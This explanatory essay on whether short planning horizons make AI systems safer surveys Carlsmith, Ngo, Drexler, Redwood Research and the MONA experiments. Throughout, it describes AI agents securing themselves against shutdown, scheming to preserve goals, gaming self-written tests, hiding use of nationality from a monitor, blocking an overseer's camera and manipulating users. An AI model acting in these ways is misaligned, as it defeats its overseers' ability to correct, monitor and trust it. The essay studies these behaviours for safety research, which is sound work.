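A deadline limits when results count, but a result can be a step in someone's long-term plan. Suppose an AI has ten minutes to write the email that a company's founder would have written. The founder wants to win over an investor whose money will arrive next spring, so the most accurate imitation is an email that helps bring in that money. Likewise, a model may have to work out ten chess moves itself to predict the next move of a player who thinks ten moves ahead.

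The imitation doesn't give the AI a new reason to keep itself running, and designers can choose which people and which tasks it imitates. The objection therefore applies only to objectives that involve imitation. That is still a large class, because most language models start training by predicting text that people wrote.

### Power within the ten minutes

An AI system with a deadline still has reason to gain power that is useful before the deadline. Suppose a laundry robot has ten minutes to fold shirts, folds one a minute, and can secure itself against shutdown in two minutes. It has reason to do so if the risk of an immediate shutdown is above 20 percent. The threshold is higher if the shutdown is equally likely to come at any moment. Let q be the chance that it comes at all. Without protection, the robot loses an average of five shirts when it is interrupted, so it expects to fold 10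 − 5q. If it spends the first two minutes on protection, it folds eight shirts unless it is interrupted during that time, so it expects to fold 8(1 − 0.2q). Protection is better only if q is above about 59 percent.

The lower threshold is the time needed for protection divided by the time available. Two minutes of protection can be worthwhile at a risk of just over 3 percent if the agent has an hour to work, about 0.14 percent if it has a day, and about 1 in 2.6 million if it expects to work for ten years. Greater ability reduces the threshold, as a later deadline does. A robot that needs only six seconds to secure itself might do so in a ten-minute task if the risk exceeded 1 percent.

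The same applies to seizing power on a larger scale. If taking over the world requires at least a day, an agent with a ten-minute deadline has no reason to begin. Redwood Research emphasizes how long the AI thinks its episode is. An AI that expects its reward after building a single training environment probably can't disempower people first. If it regards its whole deployment as one episode, takeover becomes a more plausible way to get a high reward. More capable systems could take over faster, so designers would have to keep shortening deadlines as capabilities improved. For an extremely capable system, even a few seconds might be too long.

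### Harm after the deadline

An agent that doesn't care what happens after its deadline can do damage without seeking power. The laundry robot would burn out its own motor to fold an eleventh shirt. A construction AI whose goal ended at the handover might put up a building that passes inspection and collapses a week later. Shortening the horizon could therefore make an AI more destructive, until it has too little time to do much damage.

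Developers usually want their systems to avoid harm that would come after the deadline. Carlsmith gives the example of a user who asks for help building a bomb. The developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for a decade, but a model that cares only about results within the conversation has no reason to refuse. One remedy is for the model to care about the answer itself, not only its results. Carlsmith notes that a model could care whether its answer is honest without caring about the consequences, and it could care in the same way whether its answer contains bomb instructions. This remedy works best for dangers that someone has foreseen.

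A designer could also lower the score if a person would judge the world to be in greater danger at the tenth minute than at the start. This penalty makes the goal depend on the future again, through that person's forecast. It also gives the agent a reason to hide dangers, although with so little time the agent may find it easier to work honestly than to deceive anyone. Indifference to later harm makes a deadline unsuitable for any task with serious delayed effects that nobody can check in time.

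### Computing that nobody meters

A designer can replace a fixed deadline with a charge for each minute of work. Let U be the number of shirts folded, from 0 to 10, and suppose the agent maximizes

U − λT

where T is the number of minutes it takes and λ is the charge per minute. It will never work for longer than 10/λ minutes, because the charge would then exceed anything it could gain. At half a shirt per minute, the limit is twenty minutes. If T measures computing instead of time, the same algebra limits how much computing the agent uses, but only the part that the meter records.

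The earlier model, which loses 0.0001 points for each thinking token, can solve a problem with 6,000 tokens of its own and lose 0.6 points. It can instead use 100 tokens to ask another model, which then thinks for 20,000. If the penalty doesn't count the other model's tokens, the first model loses only 0.01 points. Delegating more than triples the total number of tokens but cuts the penalty by a factor of sixty, so the penalty gives the model a reason to delegate that it would not otherwise have.

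Work done in advance can also go uncounted. If compute is counted only during a task, a system could use the time between tasks to fill a shared file with answers for later. A system that cares only about its present task has no reason to do this, so the file would have to come from a system with a longer-term goal or from someone else. Developers can also do more of the work beforehand by training a larger model, which typically uses more compute per token. A budget that counts only tokens would miss both the training and the extra compute per token.

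Designers can close part of this gap by penalizing an agent for every system it calls on. This is practical inside one company's data center, where the company can keep records, but much less practical once the agent hires outsiders or persuades a person to do its thinking. A penalty for elapsed time is harder to avoid by delegating, since time passes no matter who does the work. But it doesn't stop an agent from using ten thousand processors at once, so designers who want to limit both time and computing have to penalize both. If unmetered computing is easy to get, a compute budget alone does almost nothing to restrain an agent with an open-ended goal.

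### Short episodes and long goals

These objections all assume that the AI has the goal its designers wanted. Carlsmith examines whether training would produce that goal. He defines an episode as the period over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the results of its actions. In a training run from January 1 to July 1, an episode can't be longer than six months, and it may be much shorter. A beyond-episode goal concerns results after the episode ends.

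A goal with no deadline might arise because goals don't have end dates by default. Carlsmith's coin-collecting model may need to learn something extra to stop valuing coins after ten minutes. It might also start with a mix of habits and impulses that favor coins, and only later conclude, on reflection, that its goal is to get as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith compares this to people who care about the next trillion years, although evolution never selected anyone for results that far away. But Carlsmith doesn't treat the comparison as a prediction, since many people who reflect on their values still choose short-term goals.

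Training might also make a goal longer-term. A model that wants power later may work hard for reward now so that training doesn't change its goals, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Turning a model into a schemer could therefore raise its score. However, training changes a model through many tiny adjustments, and each has to improve the score. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. Carlsmith doubts that any tiny change to the connections in the man's brain would make him devote himself to the distant future, but doesn't rule out the equivalent in a model, because people have also wrongly believed that small evolutionary changes could never produce an eye.

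Training puts pressure on long-term goals whether episodes last five minutes or a month, but Carlsmith still expects shorter episodes to make beyond-episode goals less likely. A model that practices month-long tasks gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so less has to change before it starts planning past the month. Carlsmith estimates a 25 percent chance of scheming in a somewhat better-than-human model that has coherent goals, understands its situation and has trained by standard methods on varied long tasks. This estimate is a personal judgment, and Carlsmith thinks shorter tasks might lower the risk.

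Redwood Research gives another reason for optimism. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, that it should seek reward only while doing so serves its long-term goal. If that step never changes what the model does in training, it might fade and leave a model that just wants reward.

A short-term goal might not last. Redwood Research describes how one running copy of a model could take up an ambitious goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass it to other copies through shared memory. Long-term goals may be more likely to spread this way, because an agent that wants only immediate reward has little reason to shape what later copies want. Developers who establish that a model has a short-term goal at release would have to keep checking, because if the goal becomes open-ended, the deadline no longer gives the model a reason to stop.

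### Approval in place of outcomes

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has argued that myopic training has no clear safety benefit. Ngo considers training that scores each action immediately, with a discount factor of 0. To teach an agent anything useful this way, an overseer has to judge how much each action will help later. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. Ngo shows that a far-sighted agent would value its actions in exactly the same way if it received the reward

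R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the last term uses the overseer's approval of the best action available there.

Suppose the overseer gives the laundry robot 9 points for fetching the basket and 10 points for folding what is in it, which ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, the matching rewards are 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for fetching and 10 for folding. A far-sighted robot given these rewards fetches the basket only because folding earns 10 points one step later, which are worth 9 points now. Short-sighted training on the overseer's points assigns the same values, 9 for fetching and 10 for folding, so it can favor the same planning.

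This equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence its own training. If it could raise its score at some later step, far-sighted training would reward it for working toward that step, while myopic training generally would not. Ngo accepts this difference but thinks an agent is very unlikely to stumble on a way to alter the training code.

Ngo is more concerned about agents manipulating the overseer. For example, a model might write a novel one paragraph at a time, having planned a good book that is also propaganda for AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the prediction is detailed enough to judge the book, it includes the propaganda, which may persuade the overseer. If it is too vague for that, Ngo argues, it is probably also too vague to train the model to write a good novel.

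Defenders of myopic training reply that an overseer doesn't need a perfect forecast to withhold approval from a plainly dangerous step. A person who saw the robot trying to take over the neighborhood's laundries would disapprove, however many shirts it promised. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with the Google DeepMind researcher David Lindner, describes MONA as a method that tries to use such approval to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through a series of actions its designer didn't want. Preventing such hacking is a more modest aim than giving the agent a short goal.

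Ngo's arguments apply most strongly when people use immediate approval to teach an agent to produce results much later. If a trainer instead scores a ten-minute laundry session by counting the folded shirts at the end, nobody has to predict what will happen next week, and the equivalence gives no reason to expect the robot to plan that far ahead. But this kind of training can only teach tasks whose success is visible within ten minutes.

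## The case for and against limiting AI to short tasks

People can check much useful work within minutes or hours, so some researchers propose giving AI systems only short, bounded tasks. People would do longer projects themselves or divide them among a chain of separate AI runs. Long projects could then be completed without any AI system that has long-term goals.

### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI need not be a single agent with plans for the world. It could be a large collection of services, each limited in scope and duration, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft. In his view, long-horizon instrumental behavior serves only goals that concern the future, and a system that translates a sentence has no goal beyond that sentence, however intelligent it is. Gathering resources for later would only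 slow the translation, so training that strongly favors speed and low cost would tend to remove such behavior.

That pressure works only on behavior that uses more time or compute than it saves within the task. It would not remove the laundry robot's thirty-second helper, which folds enough shirts to make up for the lost time.

Drexler uses engineering design to show how a large job could be divided into services. One system talks with the client about what to build. Another turns the conversation into technical specifications, and a third generates designs, simulates them and scores them. People choose among the results. No component is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler expects competition to push people into handing over fast decisions, such as those in missile defense and financial trading, but not decisions about strategy. Strategic decisions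 allow time for thought, and a system that can make them very well can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from.

An adviser that wants its advice to succeed may manipulate the client into taking it. Suppose a bold plan would earn the client 100 and has a 50 percent chance of being accepted, while a cautious plan would earn 60 and has a 90 percent chance. An adviser scored on expected earnings recommends the cautious plan (54 against 50), and it gains from any trick that makes the client more likely to accept. Drexler proposes scoring each plan by what it would earn if the client accepted it. The adviser then recommends the bold plan and gains nothing by persuading the client. Drexler still worries that the market will favor manipulative systems, because the most appealing advice is often not the best.

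### Long plans from short-sighted systems

Carlsmith thinks short-horizon systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs in code, running brief experiments and testing security. They might also help with long projects that people couldn't manage alone. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that pursues only the reward for its next suggestion could still help if the person can recognize a good next step, because its best way to earn reward would be to suggest steps that actually lead toward the billion dollars. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such a system as a succession of agents, each with goals that cover only a very short time.

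If the person judging an AI's plan is a poor judge, a system that seeks short-term reward will probably produce a plan that looks good but doesn't work. A system with its own long-term goal could do something worse and exploit the same weakness to win approval for a plan that helps AIs take power. Short-term reward seekers are also easier to test. In Carlsmith's example, researchers ask a model to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. They can see whether it succeeded, so a model that wants reward for this task has a strong reason to try. A model with a long-term goal might fail on purpose to hide what it can do.

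Carlsmith lists several reasons to remain pessimistic. The most important long-term tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may not be able to build a system that cares only about the short term. They may also lose to competitors who train long-horizon systems directly. Finally, someone may turn a powerful short-horizon system into a long-horizon one with little effort.

### A month of research in one-hour tasks

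Suppose a weather service wants to know why its forecasting software underestimates heavy rain. A researcher would need a month, or about 160 working hours, to find out. The service splits the project into 160 one-hour tasks and starts a new AI run for each. Every run after the first receives notes from the previous run, so there are 159 handovers.

Each handover loses detail. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that splits long everyday requests in this way. Later subtasks receive the accumulated state of the task but not the full record of earlier steps. In the weather project, a run in hour 30 might test a correction that fails because of a faulty rain gauge, and record only that it didn't help. If another run discovered the faulty gauge in hour 70, it would have no reason to try the correction again.

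Instructions can disappear too. At the start, the weather service asked the AI not to use last year's storms, which it is saving for a final test. The instruction doesn't affect the work for weeks, so it is easy to leave out of the notes. If each set of notes has a 99 percent chance of preserving it, the chance that it reaches the last run is 0.99¹⁵⁹, or about 20 percent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns of the same problem with safety constraints. A method of compressing notes that keeps whatever is relevant to the task can drop a constraint that never comes up until the agent violates it. The weather service can prevent this particular loss by giving every run the full original request.

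A single long run can still involve handovers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on long tasks for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Whenever the text a model was working from passed 130,000 tokens, their software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. They also compared one long attempt with several shorter, independent ones using the same total number of tokens. Dividing the tokens worked best on medical and academic questions, and worst on tasks such as software engineering, where each step changes what the next one has to work with. The shorter attempts shared no notes, so the comparison measures the disadvantage of separate attempts when it is greatest.

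Starting afresh can also help. *The Horizon Gap* cites tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of failure and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the model's memory filling up. A new run might escape such a loop, unless the notes passed to it carried over the confusion.

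Better notes make the chain more competent, but they don't by themselves give it a long-term goal. Suppose a run in the first hour could spend thirty minutes getting access to a second computer, which would save ten minutes in each of the 159 later runs. If the run's only goal is a high score for its own hour, it won't do this, because it would lose half its working time. If its goal is the success of the whole project, it will, because the later runs would save more than 26 hours. *OneDayAgent* keeps the original request as the overall intent that every subtask must serve. This is a sensible way to stop a project from drifting, but it gives each short run the long-term goal.

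If the runs adopt that goal, the chain has much the same reasons to gather resources and protect the project as a single month-long agent would. A run would have no reason to avoid ending after an hour, since its successor would continue the work, but it would have a reason to stop the weather service from canceling the project. If each run instead wants only approval for its own hour, it will follow the plan in the notes only as long as the overseer rewards it for doing so. Bargains among the runs could weaken this protection, as with the trading agents that each last a day.

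Handovers also give people a chance to intervene. Drexler points out that designers can separate a computer's performance of a task from its memory, and that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. If the notes are the only link between runs, a person can read everything that passes from one to the next. At five minutes each, reading all 159 sets of notes would take about 13 hours, which is little for a month of research. Checking once a day would take less than two hours in total, but eight runs would go by between checks.

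Developers may be tempted to have a program pass the notes along unchecked. Carlsmith cites a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a system that only makes plans is one line of code away from something much more frightening. Carlsmith agrees that the conversion could be easy but replies that the wrong command can make many useful things dangerous. Developers can guard against a dangerous use more easily than against a system that already has a long-term goal and hides it.

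### Restricting long-term planners by law

Michael Cohen, one of the designers of BoMAI, has since argued for legal limits on long-term planning agents. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them, and that reporting should be mandatory. They worry that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control.

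Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing each agent before release, which might seem a milder alternative, would uncover these tendencies. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, explains that testers may have to give an agent an opportunity to bypass human control to find out whether it would. A real opportunity makes the test dangerous, but a capable agent may notice that an opportunity is fake and behave well.

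A rule like this needs to account for short runs chained together. The weather service could say that it uses no long-term planner, only 160 runs that each last an hour. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Under such a rule, 160 runs with nobody checking between them could count as one long sequence. If a person reviewed the notes between runs and could stop the work, the runs might count as several shorter sequences. Regulators would then have to judge whether the review was real.

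### Work that takes longer to judge

The strongest practical objection to short tasks is that some results appear late. Every hour of the weather project might look productive even though an early choice of data has made the conclusion worthless. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains that long tasks often give feedback only at the end, which makes it hard to learn which steps were responsible for the result. An agent can also succeed after taking needless risks, and a score based on success won't penalize those risks. Anyone who scores each hour separately faces the forecasting problem that Ngo raised.

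Customers will also want systems that take over whole projects. Carlsmith expects demand for agents with long-term objectives, such as running factories, even though short-horizon systems could do parts of the work with people involved. A company trying to maximize its profit over a year may not want to approve each hour's work. But developers can't easily train an AI by letting it run the company for a year, rewarding it and starting again, because training would take many year-long runs.

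Carlsmith describes a shortcut in which trainers use short episodes and reward actions that seem likely to bring about the long-term result. If this works, the AI comes to care about a result beyond the episode, but the trainers may be unable to tell exactly which one, since a strategy that looks good for the company in three years could also do great harm to others. Commercial demand for long tasks could therefore produce systems with long-term goals even if no training episode lasts more than an hour.

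Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. In a June 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Shah accepted that developers might accidentally train models to deceive. But Shah said developers won't use reinforcement learning on runs that last a year, and "maybe" will on runs of "a week or a month at most". Wiblin's written summary gives a week as the current maximum. By default, Shah expects a model trained this way to learn to cheat when cheating will raise its score by the end of the run, and thinks taking over the world would help only with a much longer-term goal. Shah considers it plausible that short-term deception could grow into long-term ambition, and knows of no argument that rules it out, but doesn't think we should expect it by default.

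This is a good reason to doubt that training directly rewards plans lasting decades. It is less reassuring about week-long plans, since an agent with a week to work has reason to protect itself against even a small risk of shutdown. Carlsmith notes that a model trained on month-long episodes would have reason to help seize control of its reward if the attempt would bring reward within the month.

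Trainers can also extend the horizon by accident. If they later change the rewards for earlier episodes, a model might come to want its score never to be edited, which would give it a reason to hold power indefinitely. Meanwhile, runs are getting longer, and OpenAI has described models that may act autonomously for days or weeks.

### How many tokens a long task takes

Capping compute is one way to limit AI agents to short tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in 2026, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models. On average, each doubling in length took nearly three times as many tokens.

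This measures what a model can do, not how far into the future its goals extend. A model could complete a 14-hour task without having any goals about what happens afterward, or it could have a goal that spans centuries and run out of tokens after two hours. AISI's budgets were external cutoffs, not part of the model's objective.

Longer tasks need more tokens, even in the successful runs that use the fewest. According to AISI, a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week's work needs billions. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. A cap can therefore block long tasks without affecting short ones, at least in cybersecurity and software engineering, where AISI has tested the relationship between task length and token use. Extra tokens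 don't always help. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off for models from every release period, though newer models can make use of more tokens.

A fixed token cap also allows longer tasks as models improve. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete with 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models have exceeded that trend. At the estimated pace, a cap that now allows two-hour tasks would allow nearly twelve-hour tasks a year later. To keep agents to two-hour tasks, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap and count the tokens used across a whole chain of runs.

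Developers can also put models to work on tasks that use far more computing than any in their training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published by the research organization Forethought, calls a model's ability to keep improving in this range compute extrapolation. To keep a few unusually large training tasks from distorting the measure, Tillman sets the boundary at a level N, chosen so that 99 percent of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The slope p compares the gains beyond N with those predicted by the earlier trend:

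actual performance at C = f(N) + p[f(C) − f(N)]

Here C is the larger amount of compute and f is the curve fitted to performance up to N. Suppose a model scores 60 percent at N, and the curve predicts 80 percent at ten times as much compute. If the model actually scores 70 percent, the slope is 0.5.

Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had almost no ability of this kind, and that developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps just in some fields. It should be easiest in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize partial progress. Outsiders usually don't know how much compute a model used per task in training, so they can't easily check.

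If Tillman is right, the length of the longest training run doesn't limit how long a model can work usefully. By Shah's argument, a model trained on runs of up to a week will aim for a high score by the end of the week. If its developers then give it a ten-week project, it might treat each week as a separate task, or it might treat all ten as one long episode and start protecting its position in the first week so that it can score well at the end of the tenth. A model with either tendency would have earned the same reward in training.

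## Training experiments that shorten the planning horizon

The cleanest test of short-horizon training is to train two copies of an AI system with the same rewards and change only how far ahead the training counts those rewards. *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, reports the best-known experiments of this kind. They concern multi-step reward hacking, in which a cheat earns reward only if the agent carries out at least two steps of it.

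Suppose an inspector scores the laundry robot from a photograph of the finished stack. The robot could turn the camera to show only the top shirt, then fold only that shirt. Turning the camera earns nothing by itself, and folding one shirt would normally score poorly, but doing both earns full marks for a minute's work.

### Rewarding one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

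r(s, a) + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r(s, a) is the reward for the action itself. The robot learns to turn the camera because of the discounted rewards that come after it.

MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, makes two changes. The first is to delete every term after r(s, a), which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Training then no longer reinforces turning the camera, but it doesn't reinforce fetching the basket either, since that also pays only later. The second change is to add a reward for actions that an overseer expects to be useful, so that the agent maximizes

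r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. An overseer approves of fetching the basket because its purpose is obvious. The overseer doesn't need to recognize that turning the camera is the first half of a cheat. If it seems to serve no purpose, it earns no approval, and the robot has no reason to learn it.

*MONA* includes a theorem about which parts of the future such an agent has a reason to influence. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it could raise the agent's score. To find these incentives, the researchers draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The agent has a control incentive over a state if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that state, to something the agent is trying to maximize.

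Ordinary training credits an action with every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to influence all the later states that lead to those rewards. MONA credits the action with only the reward and approval for that one step, so the agent has an incentive to influence only the state that the action immediately produces. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its present action, but not to make the overseer easier to mislead at later steps.

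The theorem doesn't guarantee good behavior, because an agent could still complete a long cheat if each step happened to earn reward by itself, and it might have picked up a goal from another part of its training. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. In one small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

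A trainer can also choose a horizon between these extremes by counting rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and ignoring all later ones. This makes the incentives harder to analyze. Suppose the robot counts rewards over the next five minutes. Its reward in minute five depends on how it behaves then, when it will be counting rewards up to minute ten. Rewards beyond the horizon can therefore still affect what it does now, though the researchers expect this to be less harmful than ordinary training.

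### Easy tests and worthless programs

In the first of the paper's three main experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a program it had not yet written, each with a sample input and the expected output. For a program that sorts lists, the input might be 3, 1, 2 and the output 1, 2, 3. Another language model graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem.

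The model then wrote the program. It earned up to 1 point for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 points for each character of code. The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much. This scoring was deliberately flawed, because ten copies of one easy test would get full marks in the first step and make the second step trivial.

The researchers used the same rewards for both kinds of training. With ordinary training, a high score for the program also reinforced the tests the model had written for it. With MONA, only the grade, which served as the overseer's approval, reinforced the tests, and only the program's score reinforced the program.

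After 300 to 400 rounds of training, both models made fewer obvious mistakes, but their tests had begun to differ. In one problem, the program had to capitalize the first and last letter of every word in a text. The model with ordinary training tested it only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tested it on whole sentences.

By about round 500, the model with ordinary training was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned its input unchanged, so it passed all ten tests. It also earned another 0.016 points for being eight characters shorter than a correct solution. Later in training, the model settled on programs that returned the same fixed answer every time. The MONA model solved the sorting problem with Python's built-in sorting function and kept improving.

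The researchers trained ten models with ordinary training and ten with MONA. On average, the ordinary models scored higher on the tests they wrote for themselves, while the MONA models scored higher on a separate set of good tests that neither group saw. Both groups tried the cheat during training, so lack of exposure doesn't explain why the MONA models avoided it.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at problems like these, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They think this affected what the models tried and learned. The experiment is good evidence that the planning horizon made the difference in this setup. But because the researchers planted the scoring flaw and used an artificial starting point, the results don't show how often the same cheat would appear in normal training.

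### A monitored decision and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that decisions based on the applicant's nationality would score higher, and a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. With ordinary training, the model's decisions came to depend on nationality even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The researchers confirmed this by changing the nationality on otherwise identical applications. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

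The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden reasoning, but it does not show that the monitor taught the first model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that the model tended to avoid the subject before training.

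The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a much simpler agent on a grid of sixteen squares. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. It earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. A run lasted at most fifty steps, so the penalties could never outweigh the point for the second box. An agent that looked far enough ahead therefore always gained by cheating if it had time to finish.

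The researchers varied the agent's horizon from one step to the whole run. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. Cheating became more common as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, though, they could find a horizon at which it performed well without cheating. They could also use a longer horizon safely if blocking the camera took more boxes. But a trainer who doesn't know what cheats are possible can't calculate the safe horizon and would have to choose it cautiously.

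In a further test, the researchers applied MONA to an agent that always cheated, and the agent learned to stop. This suggests that short-horizon training does more than keep agents from discovering the cheat.

Ordinary training doesn't always lead to multi-step cheating. The researchers also had pairs of agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating and earned more when they coordinated, but they always went back to competing, as they did with MONA. The researchers called the result inconclusive and suspected a problem with their training setup.

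### The overseer's part

MONA doesn't prevent a cheat that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could wait until the second step and write a program that recognizes the ten tests and prints the expected answers. The researchers advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately. Each step should also be too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it, which could mean very small steps for a very capable agent.

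An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action is the score that a human expert would get by taking over right after it. An agent that always picks the action with the highest total then does at least as well as the expert, because it can always copy the expert's choice. But it won't learn a good plan that the overseer can't understand. *MONA* gives the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

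Because of this drawback, the researchers intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer reliably judge. They don't recommend it for current systems, where people can usually still detect and correct cheating.

An overseer could try to make better forecasts by watching what happens after each action, but this can bring the cheating back. In the loan task, the researchers based the approval for each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality. It no longer had a reason to cooperate with its later self, but it could exploit the copy.

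Asking better forecasters has a similar problem. If the overseer set up a betting market on the final score, traders who noticed the trick in a summary would correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. MONA is safe because the overseer approves a plan only when it makes sense to them, and a forecast of the score can be accurate even when the plan doesn't.

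In practice, developers would probably have to train another AI system to give most of the approval. Heath (2026) tried a simple version of this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first checked the original result against data the DeepMind researchers had released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent. This check confirms the researchers' reading of their data but doesn't replicate the experiment.

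Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two small statistical models trained on recorded runs. One estimated how likely a move was to belong to an honest run, and the other how likely it was to belong to a cheating one. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best of these experiments, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of runs.

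Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most experiments used a single run. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to exploit the approval. The result does show that a low rate of cheating means little unless the agent can also do the task.

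### Influencing people over short and long horizons

The people an AI system serves are also part of its environment, and it may be able to score higher by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this depends on the planning horizon. Its examples are mathematical models, not trained systems.

In one experiment, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The system loses 100 points for the first one because Bob dislikes it, but that theory turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system earns 100 points for each one after that. Its total score is positive only from the third recommendation onward. If the system looks just one step ahead, it counts only the initial loss, so it has no incentive to show Bob the first theory.

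Clickbait brings a system more reward now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon would not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube looked into longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Shortening the horizon removes the incentive for slow manipulation, but it can strengthen the incentive for manipulation that is rewarded immediately, and no single horizon is safe for every product.

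### How retraining can restore a long horizon

Training that rewards only immediate results can still produce far-sighted behavior if a slower process around it selects for long-term results. The machine learning researchers David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike demonstrated this in 2020, in work on what they called hidden incentives. In their simplest test, an agent repeatedly chose between taking a larger reward now and taking a smaller one to improve its situation at the next step. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should always take the larger one.

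The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically compared a group of these agents and replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Some of the agents now learned to invest in the next step. The training inside the loop was as short-sighted as before, but the outer loop compared agents over many steps. Suppose investing subtracts 1 point now and adds 3 points at the next step. Over a long period, an agent that always invests earns about 2 points more per step than one that never does, so the outer loop tends to keep it.

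Some agents learned to invest even without the outer loop, because of how their learning algorithm worked. The researchers fixed this by repeatedly moving the agents between copies of the environment. An agent that invested then left the benefit to whichever agent came next, so investing no longer improved its own score. A company can't easily do this with a product that has only one population of users.

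Repeated retraining can have the same effect when the data include long-term results. Suppose a laundry robot folds one shirt a minute for an eight-hour day. Its trainer records each action the robot takes, including some random ones, and how many shirts it has folded by the end of the day. The trainer then teaches the robot to pick whichever action has led to the most shirts, and repeats the process with new data. Each decision gets its own score, and the robot never has to plan beyond its next action.

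At first, the robot folds all day and finishes 480 shirts. In one random experiment, it spends an hour collecting parts for a second robot, then goes back to folding and finishes 420. In another, it already has the parts after the first hour and spends the second hour assembling them. The two robots then fold for six hours and finish 720 shirts. The first round of retraining therefore teaches the robot to assemble a second robot if it has the parts, but not to collect them.

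Once the robot has learned this, collecting parts leads to a day with 720 shirts instead of 420. The next round of data includes this result, so the robot learns to start each day by collecting parts. It has learned a two-hour plan even though each round trained it only on which action to take next. This is a version of policy iteration, a standard method. If the number of situations is finite and the data accurately cover every choice in each one, enough rounds produce the same plan as fully far-sighted training.

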